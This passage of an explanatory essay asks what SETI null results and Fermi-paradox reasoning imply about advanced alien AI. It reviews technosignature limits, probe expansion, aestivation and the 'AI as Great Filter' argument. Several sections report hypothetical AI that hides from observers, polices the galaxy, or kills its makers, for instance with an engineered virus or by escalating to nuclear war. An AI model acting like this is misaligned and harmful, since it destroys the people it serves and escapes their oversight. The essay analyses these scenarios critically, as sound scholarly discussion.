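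Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026) give a much tighter limit in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*. From 19,617 galaxies, they infer that at most 0.016% turn more than 21% of a Milky Way's worth of starlight into heat at about room temperature. This limit is probably too tight. Their formula implies that it is based only on the about 18,600 galaxies whose data exclude that much heat, which leaves out the other thousand or so. If waste heat makes a galaxy bright in the infrared, we should expect to find it in the omitted galaxies.

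Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, criticise the same study for removing galaxies that look as if they have bright central black holes or bursts of star formation, since a galaxy full of Dyson spheres could look similar. Curtis and colleagues studied only 129 galaxies but modelled the stars, dust and black hole in each. They created 1,419 test cases, most with artificial waste heat added, and checked how much their method could recover. In galaxies with little star formation, it could detect swarms that captured as little as 4–5% of the starlight. They found no swarms in the real data. By the rule of three, a perfect search of 129 galaxies that found none would limit the share of galaxies with swarms to 2.3%. Their limit is 2.6% for swarms that capture a quarter of the starlight. This is much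 looser than the limit from Huang and colleagues, but it is easier to trust because Curtis and colleagues measured their detection rate.

| Search | What it looked for | Upper limit on how common it is |
|---|---|---|
| Margot | Narrow signals of at least 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, always aimed at Earth | 0.0063% of stars within 20,000 light-years |
| Croft | Steady broadband transmitters above 10⁹ watts per hertz | 0.015% of eligible Sun-like and hotter stars within 326 light-years |
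| Suazo and Zackrisson | Dyson spheres that capture 90% of a star's light | 0.002% of stars within 326 light-years |
| Huang and colleagues | Waste heat above 21% of the Milky Way's starlight | 0.016% of nearby galaxies, probably too strict |
| Curtis and colleagues | Swarms that capture 25% of a galaxy's starlight | 2.6% of galaxies |

These results limit how common very large projects can be. If most galaxies contained an AI that had put a Dyson sphere around every star, we would know by now. But they reveal very little about an AI that runs on a small part of one star's output, because its waste heat would be far below what any of these surveys could detect.

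### If no signal has reached us

Perhaps the searchers found nothing because no signals were passing Earth. Grimaldi (2023), in *Inferring the rate of technosignatures from 60 yr of nondetection*, works out what would follow if no artificial signal had crossed Earth for at least 60 years.

If a transmitter broadcasts in every direction for 1,000 years and then switches off, its signal spreads through the Galaxy as a hollow shell 1,000 light-years thick. We can detect the signal only while the shell is passing over us. Before then it has not reached us, and afterwards it will not come back.

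Let Γ be the number of new emissions that start in the Galaxy each year and L their average duration in years. At any moment, an average of ΓL shells are passing over Earth. During a period of τ years, about Γτ more arrive. If the emissions are independent, the chance that no shell touches Earth at any time in the period is exp(−Γ(L + τ)). The chance that none is there at the start is exp(−ΓL). Dividing the first by the second gives the chance that none arrives during the period, given that none was there at the start:

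P(τ | Γ) ≈ exp(−Γτ)

The duration L cancels out, which helps because nobody knows how long alien transmitters last. In Grimaldi's model, where transmitters are spread through the Galaxy's disk as stars are, the formula is accurate for periods of up to about 62,000 years.

To estimate Γ from this likelihood, we also need a prior, an assumption about how plausible each rate was before we looked. Grimaldi tries three, all covering rates from one emission every 100,000 years to 100 a year. The first treats every rate in that range as equally likely, which is optimistic because most of the range is high rates. The second is less optimistic and treats every value of the square root of the rate as equally likely. The third gives each factor of ten the same probability, so a rate between 0.001 and 0.01 a year is as likely as one between 1 and 10 a year.

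| Equal probability for equal steps in | 95% upper limit on emissions in the Galaxy | Median wait for the next signal to reach Earth |
|---|---|---|
| The rate | 0.05 a year, or five a century | 60 years |
| The square root of the rate | 0.03 a year, or three a century | 170 years |
| The logarithm of the rate | 0.01 a year, or one a century | 1,800 years |

We can check the first limit by hand. At 0.05 emissions a year, we would expect three arrivals in 60 years, and the chance of getting none is exp(−3), or about 5%. This is the rule of three again, with 60 years in place of n stars. We can also check the first median wait. With that prior, the chance of waiting at least another t years is about 60/(60 + t), which is one half when t is 60 and 20% when t is 240.

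The upper limits are more informative than the waiting times because they depend less on the prior. Across the priors, the limits differ by a factor of five and the waits by a factor of 30. Sixty years of silence can rule out high rates, but it can't distinguish one emission every thousand years from one every hundred thousand, so the relative probability of those rates depends on the prior. Grimaldi acknowledges that even the third prior is somewhat optimistic, because it assumes a minimum rate. If we lowered that minimum by a factor of 100, the same formula would give a median wait of about 18,000 years.

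The result is otherwise fairly robust. If half of all emissions were narrow beams pointing in random directions, most of those beams would miss us, so the upper limits would double, but the waits would hardly change for the two more optimistic priors. A rate that changed slowly over hundreds of thousands of years would make little difference. However, the waits are for a signal to cross the Earth, and we might not notice it.

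The assumption that no signal has crossed Earth is less plausible if signals last a very long time, as a durable machine's might. Suppose one signal starts every 10,000 years and lasts 100,000 years. On average, about ten would be crossing Earth at any time, and the chance of none would be exp(−10), or about 0.005%. Either such long signals are much rarer than that, or we are missing them.

### If signals arrived and we missed them

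Many SETI researchers prefer the explanation that we are missing them. It sounds more hopeful, because if signals have been reaching us all along, better telescopes should soon find one. Grimaldi (2026), in *Undetected Past Contacts with Technological Species*, tests this by assuming that n signals crossed the Earth unnoticed in the past τ = 65 years. The paper calls each crossing a contact, even if nobody noticed it. With a prior that treats every factor of ten alike, the expected rate of emissions in the Galaxy is:

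Γ = n / [χ(L + τ)]

Ignoring travel time, a signal that lasts L years will be passing Earth at some point in a period of τ years if it starts within a window of L + τ years. If n signals did so, they started at a rate of about n/(L + τ) a year. The factor χ corrects for direction, and equals 1 if the signals go out in all directions. It is smaller if some are beams, because we then have to allow for the beams that didn't reach Earth. For example, five undetected signals that each lasted 1,000 years and went out in all directions would imply 5/1,065 emissions a year, or about one every 213 years.

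Grimaldi then asks how many signals we must have missed for there to be a 95% chance that at least one signal from within a given distance of Earth is detectable now. If our telescopes could detect signals from anywhere in the Galaxy, and the signals last at least 1,000 years, the answer is only five. Each missed signal roughly halves the chance that no signal is reaching Earth today, so five reduce it to about 3%.

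If we can detect only nearby signals, we would need to have missed many more of them, because missed signals could have come from anywhere in the Galaxy and only a small share would have come from our neighbourhood. For long-lasting signals, if a small share s of transmitters is within range, we need about 3/s missed signals to have a 95% chance that one is detectable now. The region within 1,000 light-years of Earth contains roughly 0.02% of the volume of the Galaxy's disk, so we would need to have missed on the order of 10,000 signals since 1960, or about one every two days. At smaller distances, halving the range multiplies the number by up to eight, because a sphere half as wide has an eighth of the volume.

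Within a few hundred light-years, the required number of missed signals can be larger than the number of habitable planets in that region. The comparison is a little loose because the missed signals need not have come from there, but it is hard to believe that so many reached us without anyone noticing one. The required number is even larger for short signals, because most of those that reached us in the past have already gone. To keep the number below one missed signal a year, we would need to be able to detect long-lasting signals from about 12,000 light-years away.

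Grimaldi considers two scenarios that would make nearby detections more likely without so many missed signals. Almost all the transmitters might lie within about 1,000 light-years of Earth, or their number might have risen sharply about 1,000 years ago. We have no independent reason to believe either. Lowering the required chance of detection from 95% to 50% reduces the number of missed signals only by a factor of about four.

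This shows that "we have probably just missed them" is a poor reason to expect a discovery nearby. Even if we could detect signals from the whole Galaxy and were 99.9% sure that at least one was there, the model would lead us to expect fewer than ten. Nearby searches may still be worth paying for, since even a small chance of such an important discovery could justify the expense.

### An AI that emits nothing

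Both of Grimaldi's papers are about the rate of detectable emissions. An AI that emits nothing we could detect doesn't add to that rate, so the Galaxy could contain one such AI or a million without changing any of the limits. Grimaldi says that the lack of detections does not constrain the existence of alien technology as such.

Suppose we start with a 25% chance that a region contains a loud AI, a 25% chance that it contains only a quiet one, and a 50% chance that it contains none. We then run a search that would certainly find a loud AI but could never find a quiet one. If it finds nothing, the chance that there is any AI falls from 50% to 33%. The chance of a quiet AI rises from 25% to 33% because we have ruled out a loud one. But "no AI" is still twice as likely as "only a quiet AI", as it was before the search, because the search would find nothing in either case.

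The silence therefore neither supports nor refutes the existence of a quiet AI. How far the null results should lower our confidence that any AI is out there depends on d, the probability that an AI would produce something we could see. An AI might emit nothing because it uses little energy, for instance, or because it is hiding. For such an AI, d is close to zero, so more than sixty years of searching have told us almost nothing about whether it exists.

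## Should we expect advanced AI elsewhere to be visible?

Whether we could see an advanced AI depends on what it does. If nearly all advanced AIs eventually spread through space and rebuild what they find, we could hardly have missed one nearby, so there are probably none. But they might instead stay small and cold, in which case one could be nearby without our seeing it.

### Crossing the Galaxy

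The case for visibility began with crewed spaceships. Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, started from what he called Fact A, that no beings from space live on Earth now. He assumed fusion-powered ships that travel at a tenth of the speed of light. Such a ship would need about nine times its own weight in fuel at departure, which he considered modest. Most stars would still be many decades away, but the crew could hibernate, live much longer than we do, or raise children on board.

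Hart then supposed that we settle the 100 nearest stars and that every colony later sends out expeditions of its own. If nobody paused between trips, the settled region would grow at a tenth of light speed and cover most of the Galaxy within 650,000 years. Pauses as long as the voyages would roughly double that time. Hart took the Galaxy to be about 10 billion years old. If another civilisation is on its way but hasn't arrived yet, it must have set out in the last two million years, or 1/5,000 of the Galaxy's age, which is also when we appeared. Hart thought this too great a coincidence. He concluded that we are probably the first civilisation in the Galaxy, and that an extensive search for radio messages would probably be a waste of money.

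In 1980, Tipler replaced the settlers with self-replicating probes. His estimate of under 300 million years is much longer than Hart's but still only about 2% of the Galaxy's age. The conclusion therefore depends mainly on the expansion starting and continuing, which Gray questioned, and little on its speed.

### Machines instead of settlers

Cheap autonomous machines make both of those things easier to believe. A colony ship has to carry air, food, shielding and a society that holds together for generations. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, points out that a machine can lie dormant for the whole journey, and that its makers can send many and lose most of them. His example is a 10-kilogram probe travelling at a hundredth of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is 12.5 gigawatt-hours, about as much as sunlight delivers to one square kilometre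 of space near Earth in nine hours. One launch a year for 10,000 years would be enough to send a probe to every star system within 100 light-years.

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates the resources needed to send self-replicating probes to other galaxies. In the paper's plan, machines take Mercury apart and turn it into solar collectors around the Sun. The collectors power further mining, which speeds up the work until Mercury is gone after about 31 years. Each probe carries a 30-gram machine that can build copies of itself as well as larger structures. For comparison, an acorn can weigh as little as a gram, and it grows into an oak tree that makes more acorns. A fixed launcher, such as an electromagnetic gun, gives the probe its initial speed, so most of the probe's mass is the rocket that stops it at its destination.

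| Rocket for stopping | Launch mass | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Probes per galaxy | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 99% | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

These times assume that the collectors put all their power into the launches. If the self-copying machine weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the launches would use all of that power for about 900 to 11,400 years. That is a long time to have no power from the collectors for anything else, but it is short compared with the age of the Galaxy.

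If we could one day send probes to other galaxies, other civilizations could have done so already. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies. For probes launched five billion years ago at 99% of light speed, the number is 388 million. An explanation of why we see no advanced AI then has to cover AIs from millions of other galaxies as well as our own.

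Armstrong and Sandberg think the weakest parts of their design are the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust between galaxies. At 99% of light speed, hitting a speck weighing about a billionth of a gram is like being next to an exploding grenade. The number of probes needed grows exponentially with the amount of dust. They calculate that about 31 probes must set out for one to reach the farthest galaxies, and they round this up to 40. With ten times as much dangerous dust, their formula gives more than 10¹⁴ probes. The intergalactic part of the argument could easily be wrong. The argument about our own Galaxy is safer, because much slower probes would have had plenty of time to cross it.

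### Perhaps nobody is there

The simplest reply is that advanced AI would be visible, but there is none within reach. This seems hard to believe when there are so many stars. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that it seems so because of a mistake about uncertainty. People usually multiply single best guesses for the factors in the Drake equation, as if they knew every factor exactly.

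"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a toy example in which the chance that intelligence arises at a given star is the product of nine factors. We know only that each factor lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value in that range equally likely. If we use the best guess of 0.1 for each, the product is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations. The chance that it contains none would be e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so an empty galaxy would be extremely surprising.

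But each factor could just as well be 0.05. Halving all nine factors divides the product by 2⁹, or 512, so we would expect only 0.2 civilisations in the galaxy, with about an 82% chance that it is empty. When Sandberg and colleagues drew the nine factors at random many times, the galaxy was empty in 21.45% of cases. The average number of civilisations was still 100 because a few draws produced thousands, but in half of the draws the expected number was below about nine.

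"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" first recombines other researchers' published values for each factor in the Drake equation, which gives a 30% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. It then uses its own ranges. The most important is for the origin of life, with a middle estimate of one origin per habitable planet and a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. This implies about a one-in-three chance that life begins on fewer than one habitable planet in 10²⁰. With these ranges, the chance that we are alone rises to 52% for the Galaxy and 38% for the observable universe.

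The probabilities so far don't account for the silence. The table shows how they change with different views of what we can conclude from it.

| What the silence has established | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52% | 38% |
| None of 1,000 stars has a civilisation | 53% | 39% |
| There is no civilisation within about 59 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No civilisation has taken over any of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
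| Nobody has ever settled our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Looking at nearby stars makes almost no difference. The last row is essentially Hart's argument, and its high numbers depend on the assumption that we would know if anyone had settled here. Strictly speaking, the equation counts only detectable civilisations, so a galaxy full of quiet AI could count as empty. But most of the very low results come from low odds that life begins at all, and without life there is nobody to build an AI.

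The toy example is convincing, but the final percentages depend heavily on how rare we allow life to be. De Visscher used the same equation with a much narrower range for the origin of life. He still found a 36% chance that the Galaxy is otherwise empty, but only a 0.13% chance that the universe is. He left out the lowest values because they would require a universe far larger than the part we can test. That is a practical reason, and it doesn't make those values less likely to be true. When he tried much lower values, the chances rose to about 95% and 70%. We could therefore easily be alone in the Galaxy under either range, but being alone in the observable universe is plausible only if life might be extremely rare.

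### One exception is enough

Alternatively, advanced AI may exist elsewhere but be quiet. Hart had a general objection to explanations that rely on motives, which is that they have to hold for every civilisation at every time. For example, the inhabitants of a planet around the star Vega might have preferred contemplation to space travel in 600,000 BC, but their descendants a thousand years later might have felt differently, and civilisations around other stars might never have shared the preference.

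This objection is stronger the more civilisations there are. If 1,000 independent AIs each had a 99% chance of staying quiet, the chance that all stayed quiet would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. With only ten AIs, it would be about 90%. Hart's demand is a little too strict, because different AIs can be quiet for different reasons. If three independent causes each silenced 90% of AIs, only one AI in 1,000 would not be silenced by any of them. The chance of hearing nothing from 1,000 AIs would then be about 37%.

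The AIs might not be independent either. A physical limit would apply to all of them, or one early AI could keep the others quiet. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine an early civilisation that places unobtrusive "police probes" everywhere to stop anyone else from expanding. The probes fly straight to distant galaxies instead of hopping from star to star, so they can reach everything in two or three generations of copies, which gives the original goals little opportunity to drift. This scenario is the best answer to Hart, since it requires only one decision instead of thousands that happen to agree. But the early AI would have to want a quiet universe, live quietly itself and leave us alone.

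We might also live in a gap between settled regions. According to Ivliev, Geoffrey Landis proposed that settlement spreads through the Galaxy in patches because some colonies send out no further ships. Hart had dismissed this possibility, arguing that if one set of neighbours overlooked the Sun, another would soon arrive. A gap could explain why nobody is here, but not why we see no large projects in the settled regions.

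### Indifference to us

De Visscher thinks AIs could dominate the Galaxy and have no interest in biological life. To them we would be neither a threat nor a useful resource. Their messages wouldn't be meant for us, and they would avoid giving off detectable signals, which waste resources.

Physics doesn't rule out an indifferent AI, but indifference explains only why none has contacted us, not why we haven't seen one. An AI that uses a lot of energy has to get rid of the heat, whether or not it cares who notices. De Visscher replies that AIs would spread their activity thinly instead of concentrating it. That makes each source fainter but doesn't reduce the total heat, so to stay hidden the AIs would also have to use little energy overall, which is a separate assumption.

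To deal with exceptions, De Visscher suggests that AIs merge whenever they meet, leaving no rogues in the combined network. This is hard to reconcile with the speed of light. Two parts of a network that are 1,000 light-years apart need 2,000 years to exchange a question and an answer, which is long enough for one of them to change its plans. The account also predicts only what we would see in an empty Galaxy.

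### Quiet expansion

Some writers expect AI to stay in its home star system. Ivliev reports an argument by Sergey Popov that civilisations will leave more and more of their big decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would see no point in conquering the Galaxy for prestige. Ivliev agrees about prestige but thinks an AI would still want backups. A civilisation in a single star system could lose everything in one disaster, and a few archives around other stars would protect against that. He argues that sending probes to set up these archives is worthwhile if pV > c, where p is the chance of such a disaster, V is the value of what it would destroy and c is the cost of the probes. Since c is tiny, even a small p is enough to justify sending them.

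The formula leaves out the possibility that the probes become dangerous. Ivliev argues elsewhere that their makers would respond to this risk by strictly limiting how often the probes copy themselves. He therefore expects a sparse expansion by small machines that are dormant most of the time. If each probe built two or three others, there could be between a million and a billion inconspicuous sites within a few million years.

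Physics seems to allow all of this, but Ivliev's claim that civilisations which expand do so quietly has to hold without exception. If even one of them wanted more energy than a few small probes need, we might see the result. Ivliev himself uses the same objection well against the idea that every civilisation refuses to expand, since only one would have to want backups.

Unlike indifference, quiet expansion might leave old, inactive machines that we could look for on the Moon, on asteroids or in stable orbits. Because we have found none, Ivliev concludes that no civilisation with this technology arose early enough and near enough to reach us. He therefore combines quiet AI with the view that nobody is nearby. His conclusion seems premature because, as Vidal and colleagues say, we have barely looked for probes. A careful search that found nothing would support it much better.

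### Modest technology

Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, prefers the least exciting explanation that physics allows, a principle he calls "radical mundanity". He supposes that technology levels off not far above our own and that the Galaxy contains a modest number of civilisations at that level. His estimate is about 100,000, a middle value between very few and one for nearly every star. In his account, none of them builds Dyson spheres or powerful beacons, because they either can't build them or don't need the energy.

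A ceiling on technology would apply to every civilization, since the laws of nature are the same everywhere, but the evidence for one is thin. Corbet points to slower progress in computer chips and to the fall in energy use per person in the United States since 1979, but a few decades on one planet are weak evidence for a universal limit. Ivliev sees the opposite trend in plans such as SpaceX's for up to a million data-centre satellites, although he notes that these are only ambitions.

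Probes are a bigger problem, because they may not need technology much better than ours. Corbet suggests that civilisations stop exploring out of boredom and fear. After meeting perhaps 100 others at the same level, they would learn little from the next one, but their own probes could still turn on them. If probes advance at a thousandth of light speed, reaching that many civilisations would take about 1.85 million years and mean exploring about 0.1% of the Galaxy. He admits that the weakest part of his argument may be the assumption that no civilisation wants to send self-replicating probes further.

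On these numbers, we should also expect probes to have reached the Solar System, unless most civilisations find one another by radio first and never send any. If each of 100,000 civilisations explored 0.1% of the Galaxy, an average place would lie within the range of about 100 of them. Corbet expects that once some civilisations have explored a region, the others won't need to. But even if only one in every 100 explored, the territories of those 1,000 civilisations would add up to the whole Galaxy. Corbet says that an alien artefact in the Solar System would disprove his hypothesis, yet his own model of exploration makes one fairly likely.

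Corbet does make a good prediction about radio. The Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope under construction, might detect the signals that a planet like ours leaks into space from as far as 650 light-years away. If 100,000 civilisations are spread evenly through Corbet's model of the Galaxy, about ten are within that distance. Detecting no such signals would count against him, though not decisively, because a civilisation might leak detectable signals only briefly, as Garrett suggests.

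### Waiting for a colder universe

An AI might also be asleep. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through a hot summer. It starts from Landauer's limit, a physical law about computing. Erasing one bit of information costs an energy of at least

kT ln 2

where T is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat and k is a constant of nature. Computers can avoid most erasures in principle, but they still have to erase bits to correct errors.

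The universe's background radiation is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years, the surrounding temperature will settle near 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees, and the same energy could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits. An AI whose goal is to do as much computing as possible should apparently gather its resources, shut down and wait.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, found a mistake in this reasoning. The AI doesn't have to send its waste heat into the background radiation. If it has a hot object and a cold one, it can run an engine on the heat flowing between them, use the engine's work to erase bits, and put the resulting disorder into the cold object until the two reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends on how much more disorder the objects can absorb, not on how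 cold the sky is. The AI can therefore do this computing now without giving up any later benefit.

The universe is still full of matter that an AI could use in this way. An AI would benefit from waiting only after it had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up all the differences within it. Until then, Bennett and colleagues argue, it has a reason to take over as much of the universe as it can, which would presumably make it easier to see. They concede that a more realistic model of the expanding universe might undermine both their argument and the original one. For now, though, their argument removes the hypothesis's main reason for an AI to wait.

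Sandberg and colleagues, more careful about exceptions than most, accept that one unusual civilisation would spoil the explanation, so they suggest that sleeping civilisations leave machines on guard to stop others from using up the resources. They also looked for visible effects. Collisions between galaxies scatter dark matter, the invisible material that makes up most of the matter in the universe. A sleeper that valued all forms of mass would want to prevent such collisions, and the effort would be extremely bright. We see no such effort, so any sleepers near us must care only about their own region or have little use for the matter that collisions scatter.

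### Cold and dark places

An AI that doesn't want to wait could move somewhere cold instead. Ćirković and Bradbury suggest in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* that civilisations migrate towards the edge of the Galaxy as they do more computing, until matter becomes too scarce. Centauri Dreams' *Computation Between the Stars* (2018) describes a similar idea from the physicist Frank Wilczek, who thinks the most advanced quantum computing works best in cold, dark places. He also expects fast minds to be small. In a computer that takes ten billion steps a second, light travels only about an inch between steps, so the parts of a fast, coherent mind can't be much further apart than that.

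Physics allows such machines, but the advantage of moving is limited. Almost nowhere today is naturally colder than about 3 degrees above absolute zero, so moving to the outer Galaxy can't save anything like the factor of 10³⁰ that waiting seemed to offer. A fast mind may have to be compact, but its owner could still build a great many of them. One reader of the Centauri Dreams article updated Hart's objection, arguing that even if 99.999% of a civilisation preferred the cold and dark, one member who wanted the unused starlight could fill the Galaxy with machines. Astronomers can at least use the idea to decide where to look. Ćirković and Bradbury recommend the outer disk, and another reader noted that a cloud of thinking machines would be warmer than a cloud of ordinary dust.

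Bennett and colleagues suggest at the end of their paper, apparently half in jest, that we have already seen the AI's stores and taken them for dark matter. Dark matter hardly interacts with anything, so it would preserve most of the universe's mass until somebody converted it back into ordinary matter. It would serve as storage, not as a computer. Sandberg and colleagues allow that dark matter might serve as fuel, but they know of no way to confine candidate dark matter particles such as axions so that they store information reliably.

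The idea that a civilisation made the dark matter also has a timing problem. Cosmologists need dark matter to explain patterns in the cosmic microwave background, which dates from before the first stars, so the civilisation would have had to make it before there were any planets to live on. Defenders of the idea could say that only some of the dark matter is artificial, or that it imitates the natural kind perfectly, but the idea would then be untestable, like Sagan's invisible dragon.

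### What a perfect fit costs

All of these accounts fit the silence because people designed them to. As we saw, finding nothing makes quiet AI more likely only by making loud AI less likely. If an account starts with a 1% chance and no AI within reach starts with 50%, finding nothing may make that account more likely than any account of loud AI. This can feel like confirmation, but no AI within reach is still 50 times as likely.

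The aestivation hypothesis has a low starting probability because it needs six assumptions, including that early civilisations exist, that they can hold on to their territory and that their sleep is nearly invisible. If each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all six would be about 12%. Adding an assumption to answer an objection, such as that civilisations merge to prevent rogues, lowers the probability further.

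The view that nobody is there fits the silence just as well, without a special assumption about how AIs behave. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord derived its starting probability from our uncertainty about the origin of life. They knew the sky was silent when they chose their ranges, so those ranges may be somewhat biased. Still, estimates already published by other researchers, many of them optimists, gave a 30% chance that the Galaxy is otherwise empty.

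Each account of quiet AI is improbable, but their probabilities add up. Suppose we start from the 52% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy, and that the lack of settlers rules out all other civilisations unless they are quiet. If there were a 10% chance that any others would all be quiet, for whatever reason, the chance that we are alone would rise to 92%. If there were a 50% chance, it would rise only to 68%. Because every account has trouble ruling out exceptions, 50% seems too high if the Galaxy contains thousands of AIs, but it could be reasonable if it contains only one or two.

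An account that starts out improbable can become likely if it correctly predicts something we would not expect to see if the account were false. If the Square Kilometre Array picks up faint radio leakage from several nearby planets, Corbet's account of modest civilisations will become much more likely. Finding an old alien probe on the Moon would likewise make quiet expansion much more likely.

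## Does the silent sky tell us whether our own AI will be dangerous?

An AI that never affects us could still be evidence about our future. If we studied a thousand civilisations that had built advanced AI and found the builders alive and well in every one, we would have much less reason to fear our own AI. We can't study even one, yet some writers see the silence as a warning that AI destroys its makers, while others take it as a sign that AI is safer than people think.

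### Why fossils on Mars would be bad news

Both sides draw on an argument about whether the Great Filter lies behind us or ahead of us. Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, hoped that space probes would find Mars completely sterile. If life had begun independently on Mars, it would have begun twice in one solar system, and so presumably millions of times across the Galaxy. The origin of life could then hardly be the filter, which would make it more likely that the filter is still ahead of us. Fossils of complex animals would be worse news than fossils of bacteria, because they would rule out more of the early steps. (Microbes that had travelled between the two planets on a meteorite would show nothing of the kind, since life would have begun only once.)

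Suppose M civilisations have reached our stage near enough for us to see what became of them, and none has spread visibly. By the statistical rule of three, we can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/M of civilisations at our stage ever do. If M is a million, the limit is three in a million, and Bostrom sees no reason to think we would be luckier than the others. If M is zero, the rule gives no limit. Fossils on Mars would be bad news because they would raise our estimate of M.

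Hanson (2010), in *Beware future filters*, measures the filter in powers of ten. We can see more than 10²⁰ stars, and none has produced a visible interstellar civilisation, so the odds against any one star doing so must be at least that large. If only a tenth of those twenty powers of ten lies ahead of us, our chance of spreading is below 1%. If a hundredth does, our chance could be up to 63%, and we can't work out the right share from the empty sky. We might also fail to spread without dying out, since Hanson allows that we might permanently prevent ourselves from expanding.

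Bostrom lists superintelligent AI with destructive goals among the possible future filters, along with nuclear war and engineered diseases. A serious danger explains the silence only if it stops virtually every civilisation. Asteroids and supervolcanoes strike at random, so some civilisations would escape them. A collapse that delays space travel by a thousand years wouldn't explain the silence either, because some planets are billions of years older than ours. Bostrom thinks the best candidate is a technology that nearly every civilisation discovers and that nearly always leads to disaster. AI could fit that description. He adds that there may be large obstacles both behind us and ahead of us, so even a lifeless Mars wouldn't prove that we are safe.

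### Finding machines without their makers

Suppose astronomers instead found a civilisation of machines, with no trace of their biological builders. Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, thinks this would support the idea that AI is the filter. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter – Is it just a matter of time?*, think the implication depends on how far superintelligence is beyond our own technology. If it is only slightly beyond, the machines would show that a civilisation can get past our stage, which is reassuring. If it is far beyond, the attempt to reach it could be what ends civilisations, and machines on a lifeless planet would be a bad sign.

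The Great Filter is about whether anything from a planet, biological or machine, spreads and lasts. Most of us also want to know whether a species that builds AI survives. A flourishing machine civilisation would show that something can last, but its makers might have died out.

An alien AI whose biological makers were gone would be bad news about our own AI only if it had killed them. In Dick's account, cultures gradually turn themselves into machines to become more intelligent. The makers could also have died of something unrelated while their machines kept running.

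Even if we found clear evidence that an AI had killed its makers, we would learn little about how often this happens, because we are most likely to find the machines that last longest. Suppose AI destroys its makers in only 1% of civilisations, but the machines it leaves behind stay visible for a million years, while the other 99% of civilisations stay visible for 1,000 years. At any given time, machines that had killed their makers would make up about 91% of the visible civilisations. A single discovery would prove that such a disaster is possible, but to estimate our own risk from it, we would need to know how long each kind of civilisation lasts.

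### The case that AI is the filter

Bailey, who works at the US National Intelligence University, settles on AI as the explanation for the silent sky mostly by ruling out other causes. He cites an estimate that natural disasters have less than a 1 in 87,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year. That comes to at most about 0.2% over 200 years, which is far too low to stop nearly every civilisation. He thinks climate change is slow enough for an intelligent species to respond to, and he notes that nuclear weapons are hard to build and that the states that have them fear retaliation. He considers AI harder to control and says people often underestimate its risks. Bailey compares advanced AI to a second intelligent species on the same planet and points to the extinction of the Neanderthals. He recommends a global moratorium on some forms of AI research.

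Bailey's argument by elimination fails because it doesn't rule out that life is extremely rare. He rejects that possibility because it would make the Earth special, and he thinks we should assume that the Earth is typical. But as Bostrom had already pointed out, every observer lives on a planet where life arose, whether life is common or rare, so we can't treat the Earth as a random sample of planets. The hard step could still be the origin of life, or the appearance of complex cells, which arose about 1.8 billion years after simple ones and, as far as we know, only once.

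The astronomer Garrett, who expects civilisations to be detectable only briefly, describes two kinds of AI disaster in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024). Rival groups might give AI control of their weapons, and fast automated decisions could escalate a conflict into nuclear war. Later, a superintelligence might regard its makers as a nuisance and kill them, for instance with an engineered virus.

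Garrett thinks a civilisation could protect itself by settling several planets. If AI destroyed one settlement, the others could survive and learn from what went wrong. But he expects superintelligence within a few decades, whereas a self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take many decades or centuries. If every civilisation builds AI before it settles a second planet, and the AI then destroys it, each civilisation can be detected by radio for only about 100 to 200 years.

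He puts this lifetime, L, into the Drake equation. The astronomical factors together give about 0.1 a year. For the chances that life, intelligence and technology develop, he uses a combined value of 0.1, which he describes as optimistic. The number of civilisations detectable in the Galaxy at any time is then

N ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 L

With L between 100 and 200 years, N is 1 or 2. Garrett says that this agrees with the failure of searches so far.

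The silence is consistent with civilisations lasting under 200 years, but also with many other lifetimes. If they lasted 10,000 years, the formula would give 100 civilisations in the Galaxy, and existing searches could easily have missed that many like ours. Biology could also explain the silence without any disaster. Garrett notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude below 0.1. If the right value were one in a million, civilisations would have to last ten million years on average for even one to be detectable now. Garrett gets the lifetime of under 200 years by assuming that the disaster happens, so the figure is not evidence for the AI filter. Wilman and colleagues add that any other man-made disaster, or a combination of several, could give much the same number.

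If the filter lies close to our own stage of development, Wilman and colleagues expect astronomers to find many planets with signs of life and few or none with signs of technology. Future telescopes might test this. Finding this pattern wouldn't show that AI is the filter, though, because we would see the same thing if microbes were common and intelligent animals were rare.

### An AI that replaced its makers would be visible

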